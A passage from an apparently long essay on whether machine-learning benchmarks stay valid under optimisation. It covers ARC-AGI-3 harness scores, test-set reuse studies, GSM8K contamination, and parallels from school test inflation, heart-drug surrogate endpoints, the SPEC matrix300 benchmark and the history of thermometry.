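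ARC Prize now also reports results with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the figures for one model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports those for two later ones:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

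The 100% score supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with the memory features its maker designed for it, can learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as a typical person. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in one run with the adapter. ARC Prize had wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could solve the games.

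The adapted scores are much less useful for ranking models. The test is nearly saturated at that level, and each company's adapter works differently, so a small lead could come from the software around the model.

The 70.3% is better for comparing companies' models, because every model uses the same interface. On that interface, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, according to Faisal. But the 70.3% understates what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, since the same model masters the rest of the games with the adapter. The standard score partly measures how well a model takes notes. GPT-6 Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning it did, and it scored higher with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). With the adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%.

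The adapted score is more useful for choosing a model to run in software that preserves its reasoning, and the standard score is more useful if the model must work from its own written notes. Neither score shows that a model has general intelligence, and ARC Prize doesn't claim otherwise. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

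## Is the drift only overfitting, and when does a metric survive being a target?

Part of GPT-5.2's score on SWE-bench Verified came from problems it could hardly have solved without seeing the fixes in training. This is test-set overfitting, which is simple to fix because new test items remove the unearned part of the score. If the other failures described so far were also overfitting, fields could keep their metrics and just replace their test sets every few years.

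Researchers have written new test items for several of machine learning's most heavily used benchmarks. They found surprisingly little overfitting on the older benchmarks, even after years of competition for the top score. This is the best evidence that a metric can survive being a target.

### Why reusing a test set should be dangerous

Suppose a test has *n* items and researchers choose *k* models before seeing any scores. Each score is an average over the items, so it is probably close to the accuracy the model would have on an endless supply of similar items. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error for one model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, add up these chances for all *k* models:

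$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin that holds for every model at once with 95% confidence:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 items, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. A whole field could therefore share one test set for decades if nobody used the scores to design the next model.

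But researchers look at a score, change the model and test again, so the later models depend on the test items and the formula no longer applies. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says researchers should ideally keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Imagine a contest with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. A contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that by luck score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. The resulting entry will score about 57% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new questions. This 7-point error is three times the margin of error for 1,000 models fixed in advance. The error also grows roughly with the square root of the number of submissions, while the margin for fixed models hardly grows.

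### New test sets for old benchmarks

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether a decade of competition had done this kind of damage. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs of a similar age from the same website and paid online workers to pick the ones that matched each label.

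Every model did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and the new accuracy followed a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

A model that scored 70% on the old images would score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. A 10-point gain on the old images therefore corresponded to an 11.1-point gain on the new ones. Overfitting should have made the gain on the new images smaller than the gain on the old ones, because later models came from more rounds of tuning on the old images.

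Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To test this, they drew three versions of the ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. In the version closest to the original, an average of 73% of workers had matched each image to its label, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. In a version made up of the most easily recognised images, the average was 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher. So a detail of how they chose the images changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range covered by the neural networks that came after AlexNet. The experiment could not rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount.

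Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, provides a cleaner comparison. It normally splits each test set at random into a public part, which feeds a live leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the winner. The two parts should be equally hard, so a gap between an entry's scores on them suggests overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little sign of overfitting, although one contest had over 35,000 entries. Even among the top tenth of entries, the gap was usually about a point or less.

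A few contests did have large gaps. Most of these had very small test sets, one with only 90 public items, or had not split the items properly at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. They also found more small gaps than chance alone should produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to change which entries were among the best.

### Why so little went wrong

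One explanation is that researchers use little of the information they could get from the test set. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Someone submitting random guesses would rarely see a new score, and so would learn little about the test set. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers get much the same protection against overfitting without a special leaderboard if they use the test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten the best result so far.

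According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), Hardt has since called the requirement to beat the best published result the "iron rule" of machine learning. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he also argues that benchmarks reliably rank models, and that the exact accuracies matter less. The ImageNet results fit this view, since the ranking carried over to new images while the accuracies did not.

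Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. If two models are each right on 75% of images and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 63% of images (0.75² + 0.25²). Across the real pairs, the agreement expected by chance averaged 62%, but the observed agreement averaged 85%. When a new model makes nearly the same mistakes as an old one, testing it adds little risk of a lucky score.

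Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many models within the same margin, provided they choose the models in advance. This gain is modest, and they expect the full explanation to combine several causes. Another cause is the number of classes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that overfitting a reused test set is harder when a classifier has to choose among many classes, and ImageNet has 1,000.

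Koch and Peterson blame the pursuit of top scores for a monoculture in which everyone makes small changes to the current winner. Two of the explanations above imply that the same habits may also have kept the field's benchmarks usable, because small changes produce similar models, and researchers who care only about beating the record learn less from the test set.

A benchmark can even rank models correctly when everybody tunes on the test set. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five datasets. For each of eight model designs per dataset, they tried 30 random training settings and kept the one that scored best on either separate validation data or the test set itself. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data.

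| Dataset | What the model has to judge | Average gain from tuning on the test set (points) | Designs (of 8) that gain places if only one tunes on it | Designs (of 8) that gain places if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | Simplified digits | 1.1 | 3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 1.8 | 5 | 0 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 1.3 | 5 | 1 |
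| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.6 | 4 | 1 |

Giving all eight designs the same unfair advantage never changed the winner, and the only two swaps in rank were between designs too close to tell apart. When only one design had the advantage, it often overtook its rivals. The experiment used random search, which ignores earlier scores, so a person or program that learns from each result could overfit more.

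### Language models that have seen the test

Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together let researchers treat a test score as an estimate of performance on new data. The model must be independent of the test items, the items must be independent random draws from the same source as the new data, and there must be enough items. Adaptive tuning weakens the first condition a little. Language models can break it completely, because they train on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published.

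Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much models had overfit to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. Given 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was no harder.

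Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. This differs from the ImageNet result, where all the models lost similar amounts of accuracy. A model with an inflated GSM8K score could overtake one whose score wasn't inflated, much as a single cheat could overtake an honest rival in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues.

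The affected models had done more than memorise answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the effect depends on the model. After slight changes to GSM8K questions, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell by 2 points for Phi-3 Mini.

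Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs that the models had trained on the GSM8K questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the questions. The rank correlation between this probability and the drop in accuracy was only 0.36, and one of the most overfitted models did not assign the questions an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on similar problems, or picked the version of a model that did best on the benchmark.

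### Training for the test task

New test items cannot reveal every advantage a model gets from its training data. Suppose one company adds thousands of school word problems to its training data and another does not. The first company's model scores 80% on GSM8K and the second's scores 60%. Each model gets the same score on new word problems as it did on GSM8K, because the first model really is better at them. But it may not be better at reasoning in general.

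Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt described this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They argue that one family of models can look better than another only because it had more preparation. They don't regard such preparation as cheating, since developers may reasonably prepare a model for the tasks people will give it. They propose training every model on the same practice data for the task before testing it. In the example above, the second model might reach 85% after the same practice and overtake the first.

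A 2025 follow-up by Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that models often rank quite differently on related benchmarks, but much more consistently after equal preparation. Preparing the models requires practice data, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids this requirement by using reinforcement learning at test time, which needs no separate training set. Model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, differed before this step and agreed much better afterwards.

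Researchers can remove some of the distortion, but the adjusted ranking then compares how good models become after more training instead of how good they are already. That is useful to a company that plans to train a model further. The ordinary score on fresh items is more useful to somebody who will use the model as it comes. Agreement between two mathematics benchmarks also doesn't show that either of them measures reasoning outside mathematics.

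### Scores that repeat but do not matter

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that criticise evaluation in various branches of machine learning and sorted the problems into internal and external ones. A result is internally valid if it is correct for one particular dataset and metric, and externally valid if it carries over to the wider task that the dataset represents. A score that falls on fresh items of the same kind is an internal failure, while one that repeats but is a poor measure of the goal is an external failure.

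Overfitting from test-set reuse was one of the less serious internal problems. Liao and colleagues found little or none on popular benchmarks, although nearly all the evidence came from classification, and tasks that require predicting a number may be more vulnerable. Weak baselines did more harm. In recommender systems, a carefully tuned older method outperformed all the newer ones in the comparisons they cite. In information retrieval, a method from 2004 beat every neural approach developed up to 2019. Papers can also calculate the same metric differently. Different ways of preparing the text can change a BLEU score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one translation leaderboard were only 0.14 points apart.

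New test items would not have fixed the topic-model and translation metrics, whose failures were mainly external. NPMI would probably still have favoured topics full of rare technical terms in a new set of articles. Translation metrics already score new texts every year in the WMT competition, and XCOMET still placed Laniqo second for Czech when human judges put it near the bottom. A new set of SWE-bench issues with equally narrow tests would reject good fixes just as often. Drift is therefore not only overfitting, and a benchmark can pass Recht and colleagues' check but still measure the goal poorly.

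Some evidence also supports ImageNet's external validity. Recht and colleagues cite a study by Kornblith and others that found that better ImageNet models usually also did better on other image datasets. The models were first trained on each new dataset, so here too they were equally prepared. The result supports using ImageNet to judge which designs learn to classify images well, but it doesn't show that a model with 83% accuracy on ImageNet will be 83% accurate on other datasets.

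### What the lasting metrics had in common

ImageNet and the larger Kaggle contests had answers that did not depend on the methods under test. Whether a photograph shows a goldfish, for example, does not depend on the model classifying it, although some labels are less clear. Competitors could raise their accuracy only by getting more answers right, and without access to those answers it was usually easier to build a better model than to exploit the test. FID was easy to exploit, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut it by more than half on portraits just by changing how they selected images from the same generator.

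ImageNet models also normally learned from the same training images, so a higher score mostly reflected a better method. Language-model developers choose their own training data and often keep it secret, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from training data that prepared it better for the test. A large test set reduces the effect of chance on scores but doesn't correct for these differences in training data.

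None of this fully explains why ROUGE-2 lasted so long as a target, since a news article has no single correct summary. But the systems it ranked well mostly copied or lightly reworded the article. ROUGE became much less reliable once language models began to reword freely, just as BLEU and FID are less reliable for comparing systems with different designs.

Similarity between methods may therefore protect a metric in two ways. It limits overfitting, as Mania and colleagues showed, and it keeps new methods close to those used to validate the metric. But the second protection ends when a new type of method arrives, even if the test items are fresh and nobody has tried to exploit the score.

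## How did education, medicine and computer hardware discover that their measures had failed?

To find out whether a score still reflects the goal, people have to measure the goal with a second test that nobody has been trying to score well on. People in education, medicine and computer hardware have done this, and in each field the second measurement contradicted one they had been relying on.

### A test that teachers had not prepared for

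During the 1980s, many American states and school districts began judging schools by test scores, and scores rose. Critics suspected score inflation, a rise in scores that exceeds any rise in what pupils know. Researchers look for it with an audit test, a second test of the same subject with little or nothing at stake, so teachers have no reason to prepare pupils for it. As Koretz explains in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (2015), a test covers only a small part of a subject. Taking a higher score to mean better mathematics therefore assumes that pupils would also have improved on different questions. If most of the gain does not appear on a comparable test, that assumption is probably wrong.

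*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports the first study of this kind, carried out in a large, poor urban district that the researchers promised not to name. Another district had pulled out weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified.

The district published every school's median score. Until 1986 it used a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C, and then it switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, on which 3.7 is the national average for third-graders in spring, when the district held its tests. These are the mathematics results for the median school:

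| Year | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, as the district's own test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, in its first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, in its fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C, given by the researchers | 3.8 |

On its own test, Test B, the district had gained about six months of schooling in three years. On the old test, Test C, it was about four months behind its 1986 result. Pupils who took both tests in 1990 ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C, after the researchers adjusted for the age of each test's norms. At one school, the median third-grader scored at an eighth-grade level on Test B, while no school's median on Test C was above a grade equivalent of 5.1. Test B's scale stretches high scores, which may explain part of that difference.

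Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form (a different version) of Test B. The scores were within one month, or two percentile points, of the district's own results, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the gap.

The same result distinguishes score inflation from overfitting. Giving pupils a parallel form of a school test is roughly like rebuilding the ImageNet test set, and Test B passed this check. Teachers seem to have prepared pupils for Test B's kind of question rather than for particular questions, so an audit that only replaced the questions would have found nothing wrong. But the check was small, and the pupils had just practised on the real test, which could have hidden a modest drop in scores.

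The reading results were less consistent. The median school was again about four months below its 1986 result on Test C, but in 1990 it did about equally well on both tests. Reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article by a critic of this research, criticizes the study for relying on an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The objection is fair because nobody else can check the result. Later studies of whole states don't have this problem.

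### Kentucky and Texas

In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools according to changes in their scores on state tests. Its legislature also required these tests to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, with no consequences for them or their schools. NAEP was therefore an unusually fair check on the state results. According to Koretz, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test in two years, but did not rise on NAEP. After three years, the gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

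In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge.

Honest teaching can inflate scores in two ways. One, which Koretz calls reallocation, is spending more time on tested topics at the expense of untested ones. New York tested one eighth-grade algebra standard six times in four years and another not at all. A teacher who drops the untested standard can raise scores while pupils learn less algebra. The other is coaching, which teaches pupils to exploit incidental features of the questions. Four of five New York questions on scientific notation required pupils to pick the largest of several numbers written like 3.2 × 10⁵. Pupils can usually do this by finding the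 biggest raised number, without knowing what an exponent is.

Inflated scores can still reflect some real improvement. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas fourth-graders in 1994 and 1998. Reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only about 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. In mathematics, Texas pupils improved on NAEP by considerably more than pupils nationally, although their gains on the state test were larger still.

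An audit test such as NAEP can also give misleading results. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but the proportion of pupils excluded from the test rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. Wise used the state's own test results to investigate how much of the gain came from these exclusions. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* places audit questions inside the high-stakes test to try to avoid the weaknesses of separate audits. In three trials on tests whose scores were already known to be inflated, these questions often worked as intended.

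Most of the teachers and school officials doing the optimising were doing what their employers asked, much like researchers who tune to a benchmark because reviewers expect a results table. The measurement expert E. F. Lindquist predicted the problem in 1951, well before Campbell's law, writing that widespread use of a test would weaken its correlation with what it was meant to measure. Nobody tested the prediction directly for four decades. Where an audit already existed, as in Kentucky, the gap was visible within two years. Topic-model researchers, by comparison, took years to check NPMI on neural models.

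Machine-learning researchers have less excuse for such delays, because a developer can run a model on dozens of other tests overnight, while a school audit takes up lesson time and needs a district's permission. But these researchers find it harder to keep an audit independent. NAEP doesn't report results for individual schools, so a teacher gains little by preparing pupils for it, whereas a public benchmark for language models can become a target as soon as one company reports a high score on it.

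Finding the inflation did not reduce the pressure on schools either. The No Child Left Behind Act, passed in 2001, required every state to aim for 100% of pupils reaching "proficient" by 2014, with penalties for schools that fell behind. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, describe how states softened the targets with exceptions. A school with 50% of its pupils proficient and a target of 75% could pass by reaching 55%. The law that replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 requires more kinds of indicator and concentrates on the weakest schools. Ho and Polikoff also criticise the habit of validating a test for individual pupils and leaving others to validate its use in accountability later. They argue that evidence from low-stakes testing is not enough to justify high-stakes use.

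### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or clinical sign that researchers use in a drug trial in place of the outcome patients care about. If that outcome is death, a trial may need thousands of patients and several years, but a blood test or heart recording can show a response to the drug much sooner.

People who have survived a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra, irregular beats, so doctors reasoned that drugs that suppress these beats should save lives. Trials in the 1970s and 1980s were too small to settle the question, according to Wiki Journal Club. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, first tested whether one of three drugs suppressed each patient's irregular beats. It admitted only patients for whom a drug did so, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.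 Judged by irregular beats, the drugs had therefore already worked in everyone who took part.

The final report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, covers 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months (*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1991). Of the 755 patients who received a drug, 63 (8.3%) died, compared with 26 (3.5%) of the 743 who received a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 43 in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They continued with the third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped that part early too because of excess deaths (Veeva, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*).

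Torcetrapib failed in a similar way 17 years later. People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, tend to have less heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial in which 15,067 patients took a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the "bad" kind, had fallen by 24.9%.

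The patients nevertheless did worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 6.2% of the 7,533 patients on torcetrapib had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the 7,534 on the statin alone. The death rates from any cause were 1.2% and 0.8%, respectively. The investigators stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median of 550 days.

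Nobody has established why torcetrapib increased deaths. It raised blood pressure, but the patients whose pressure rose most did not die more often. Barter and colleagues found signs that the drug had harmful effects unrelated to its intended target. If those effects caused the deaths, raising HDL by other means could still have helped. But two drugs from other companies, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, raised HDL without torcetrapib's side effects and still did not reduce heart disease, as *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* recounts. HDL therefore looks like a poor surrogate for heart disease, and torcetrapib's side effects probably explain why it was harmful as well as ineffective.

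### Why correlation is not enough

In 1989, two years after CAST began, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate would have to do. A trial that tests whether a drug affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, gives the main requirement as a formula:

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S, Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S)$$

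Here $\lambda_T$ is the rate at which patients reach the true outcome *T* at time *t*, *S* is their surrogate record up to that time, and *Z* is the treatment they received. Once we have a patient's surrogate record, knowing whether they took the drug should not improve our prediction of the true outcome.

In practice, researchers usually check four conditions:

1. The drug improves the true outcome.
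2. The drug improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
4. The drug's effect on the outcome disappears after adjusting for the surrogate.

An invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows why the third condition isn't enough. Suppose that 10% of patients with a bad blood marker die, and 4% of those with a good one. Two drugs each give 600 more patients a good marker, but one of them also adds 5 percentage points to everybody's risk:

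| Treatment | Patients with a bad marker | Patients with a good marker | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 800, of whom 10% die | 200, of whom 4% die | 88 |
| Drug that only changes the marker | 200, of whom 10% die | 800, of whom 4% die | 52 |
| Drug that also adds risk | 200, of whom 15% die | 800, of whom 9% die | 102 |

In all three groups, patients with a good marker are less likely to die, so the correlation alone doesn't reveal the harm. The harmful drug improves the marker exactly as much as the good drug does, yet 14 more people die on it than on the placebo. The marker fails Prentice's requirement because, among patients with a good marker, 9% die on the harmful drug and 4% on the placebo.

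A marker can also correlate with the outcome because both have the same cause. A badly damaged heart may beat irregularly and also be likely to fail. If so, suppressing the irregular beats does not repair the damage. This could explain why encainide and flecainide did not help, but not why they caused extra deaths. The CAST report calls the mechanism of those deaths unknown.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this requirement "probably unrealistic", since few markers can account for everything a drug does. Checking it also takes a trial that records the true outcome, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. In a small trial, a surrogate can seem to meet the fourth condition only because there are too few patients to detect the remaining effect. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*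 points out that even a surrogate that meets all four conditions may not lie on the causal path to the outcome, because the conditions ignore causes that the surrogate and the outcome share.

Some surrogates have held up. In multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* found that relapses in the first year could stand in for lasting disability at two years, though only for patients in trials of one drug, natalizumab.

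The evidence for LDL cholesterol as a surrogate is broader. Statins reduce the amount of cholesterol the liver makes, ezetimibe reduces the amount the gut absorbs, and a newer group of antibodies helps the liver remove LDL from the blood. All three reduce cardiovascular events. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* contrasts the recent successes with the failure of niacin, which also lowers LDL but did not help patients already taking a statin. Because drugs that work in such different ways all help, LDL itself is probably a cause of the disease. But torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter and more patients died, so even a good surrogate can't show whether a new drug's other effects are harmful.

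### How regulators use surrogates now

Regulators responded by sorting surrogates according to the evidence for them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fully approve a drug based on a surrogate known to predict a benefit to patients. Since 1992 it has also had a faster route, accelerated approval, for serious diseases without good treatments. For accelerated approval, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company normally has to confirm the benefit later. More than 300 drugs have taken this route, according to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*.

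In 2018 the FDA published a table of over 100 surrogates that it accepts for particular diseases. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* cites reviews in which more than half of all approvals, by both the FDA and its European counterpart, rested on surrogates. Methods for testing surrogates exist, but the testing is often put off, and later confirmation doesn't always come. Of the cancer drugs approved in the United States between 2008 and 2012, 67% were approved on a surrogate. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* reports that after about four and a half years on the market, 86% of those had either shown no gain in survival or had an unknown effect on it.

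Drug companies, not patients, optimised the surrogate, by developing molecules that changed it. The closest case in machine learning is a developer choosing a topic model's settings by NPMI. Doctors had been trying to suppress irregular heartbeats for more than a decade before CAST, about as long as the longest gaps in machine learning. Once the large trials began, CAST produced an answer in under two years and the torcetrapib trial in a little over two.

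Medicine differs from machine learning in two ways. First, deaths can be counted and everyone agrees that they are bad, whereas people who read the same summary disagree about how good it is. Second, a biological surrogate doesn't become less reliable as more people target it. HDL's relationship to heart disease in untreated people stays the same however many companies try to raise HDL, while a benchmark's questions can leak into training data and its scoring rule can shape the next generation of models.

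### A benchmark that one optimisation broke

Computer makers used to advertise speeds that buyers could not compare. In 1988 several of them founded SPEC, now the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, to agree on a common test. Its first suite came out in 1989 and contained ten programs. A computer's score on each was the number of times faster it ran the program than a VAX-11/780, an older machine. The overall score was the geometric mean:

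$$\text{SPECmark} = (r_1\,r_2 \cdots r_{10})^{1/10}$$

where $r_1$ to $r_{10}$ are the ten ratios.

One of the programs, matrix300, did little except multiply 300-by-300 matrices, and it spent about 99% of its time on a single line of code. At eight bytes per number, each matrix took up 720,000 bytes, far more than a typical processor of the time could hold in its cache, the small, fast memory next to it. The processor therefore spent much of its time waiting for data from main memory.

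A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor, can use a technique called blocking to reduce the time the processor spends waiting for data. Blocking rearranges the multiplication so that the processor finishes working on small squares of each matrix before fetching more. According to John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, a new compiler for IBM's Powerstation 550 made the matrix300 benchmark run about nine times as fast in 1991 as the previous compiler had on the same machine.

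If the other nine ratios stay the same, a ninefold gain on one program multiplies the SPECmark by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25. A buyer who looked only at that score would have thought the computer was 25% faster, even if their own software multiplied no large matrices and ran no faster than before.

The remaining programs served as the independent check. SPEC required manufacturers to publish all ten ratios, so as soon as results came out, anyone could see one ratio rise sharply while most of the others hardly moved. The problem lasted about three years, until SPEC left matrix300 out of its second suite, released in 1992.

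Of the three cases, computer hardware is the most like machine learning in who did the optimising. The companies that sold the computers also tuned the compilers and reported the scores, just as AI developers train their models and announce the results. But the failure was easier to see in hardware, because SPEC's ten programs did different jobs and speeding up one of them did little for the rest. Translation metrics with similar training can all overrate the same system.

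The compiler writers had not cheated, either. Blocking gives correct answers and speeds up large matrix multiplications, so matrix300 remained an accurate measure for customers who needed those. It misled everyone else, but they could find out by timing their own software. There is no equally direct way to check whether a summary is faithful or an SAE latent means what its label says.

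## Can a discipline measure something before it knows what that thing is?

Researchers who have no direct check on a construct such as interpretability face a circular problem. To test an instrument, they need to know the quantity it is supposed to measure, which they can learn only by using an instrument. Physicists once had this problem with temperature and largely solved it. Psychologists have had it with intelligence for over a century and still disagree about what their tests measure.

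### Which thermometer is right?

*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on philosopher of science Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, describes the general problem. A scientist wants to know a quantity *X*, such as temperature, but can only observe *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. Inferring *X* from *Y* requires a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). To test that law, the scientist would have to compare values of *Y* with values of *X*, but can't get the values of *X* without a working thermometer.

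Thermometer makers marked where the fluid stood in melting ice and in boiling water, then divided the distance between the marks into equal parts. This assumes that the fluid expands evenly, and different fluids gave different answers:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even the thermometer's fixed points were less reliable than they look. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. Steam at a set pressure proved a steadier standard than the water.

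De Luc also tried to find out which fluid measured temperature correctly. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But the calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. In 1808 the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this, or could without a thermometer they already trusted. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and a rival theory implied that they were cooler.

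The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until scientists choose one as the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that such choices are not arbitrary in practice, because scientists base them on evidence and later replace them with better ones.

### Regnault and Kelvin

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked an easier question, whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. If an object can have only one temperature at a time, two thermometers that give different readings for it cannot both be right. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0°C and another read 360.5°C. He then compared two air thermometers, one filled to about three-quarters of the other's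 pressure. Their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, so he chose the air thermometer.

Regnault's test needed almost no theory of heat, so Dalton's kind of objection did not apply. But it proved less than De Luc had hoped. According to NYU's notes, Regnault never showed that air expands evenly, and he had no results for much higher temperatures. He was also lucky that only one type of thermometer passed. A thermometer filled with another gas drifted about 3 degrees away from the air thermometer. If thermometers filled with that gas had agreed with each other as well as air thermometers did, his test could not have chosen between the two types.

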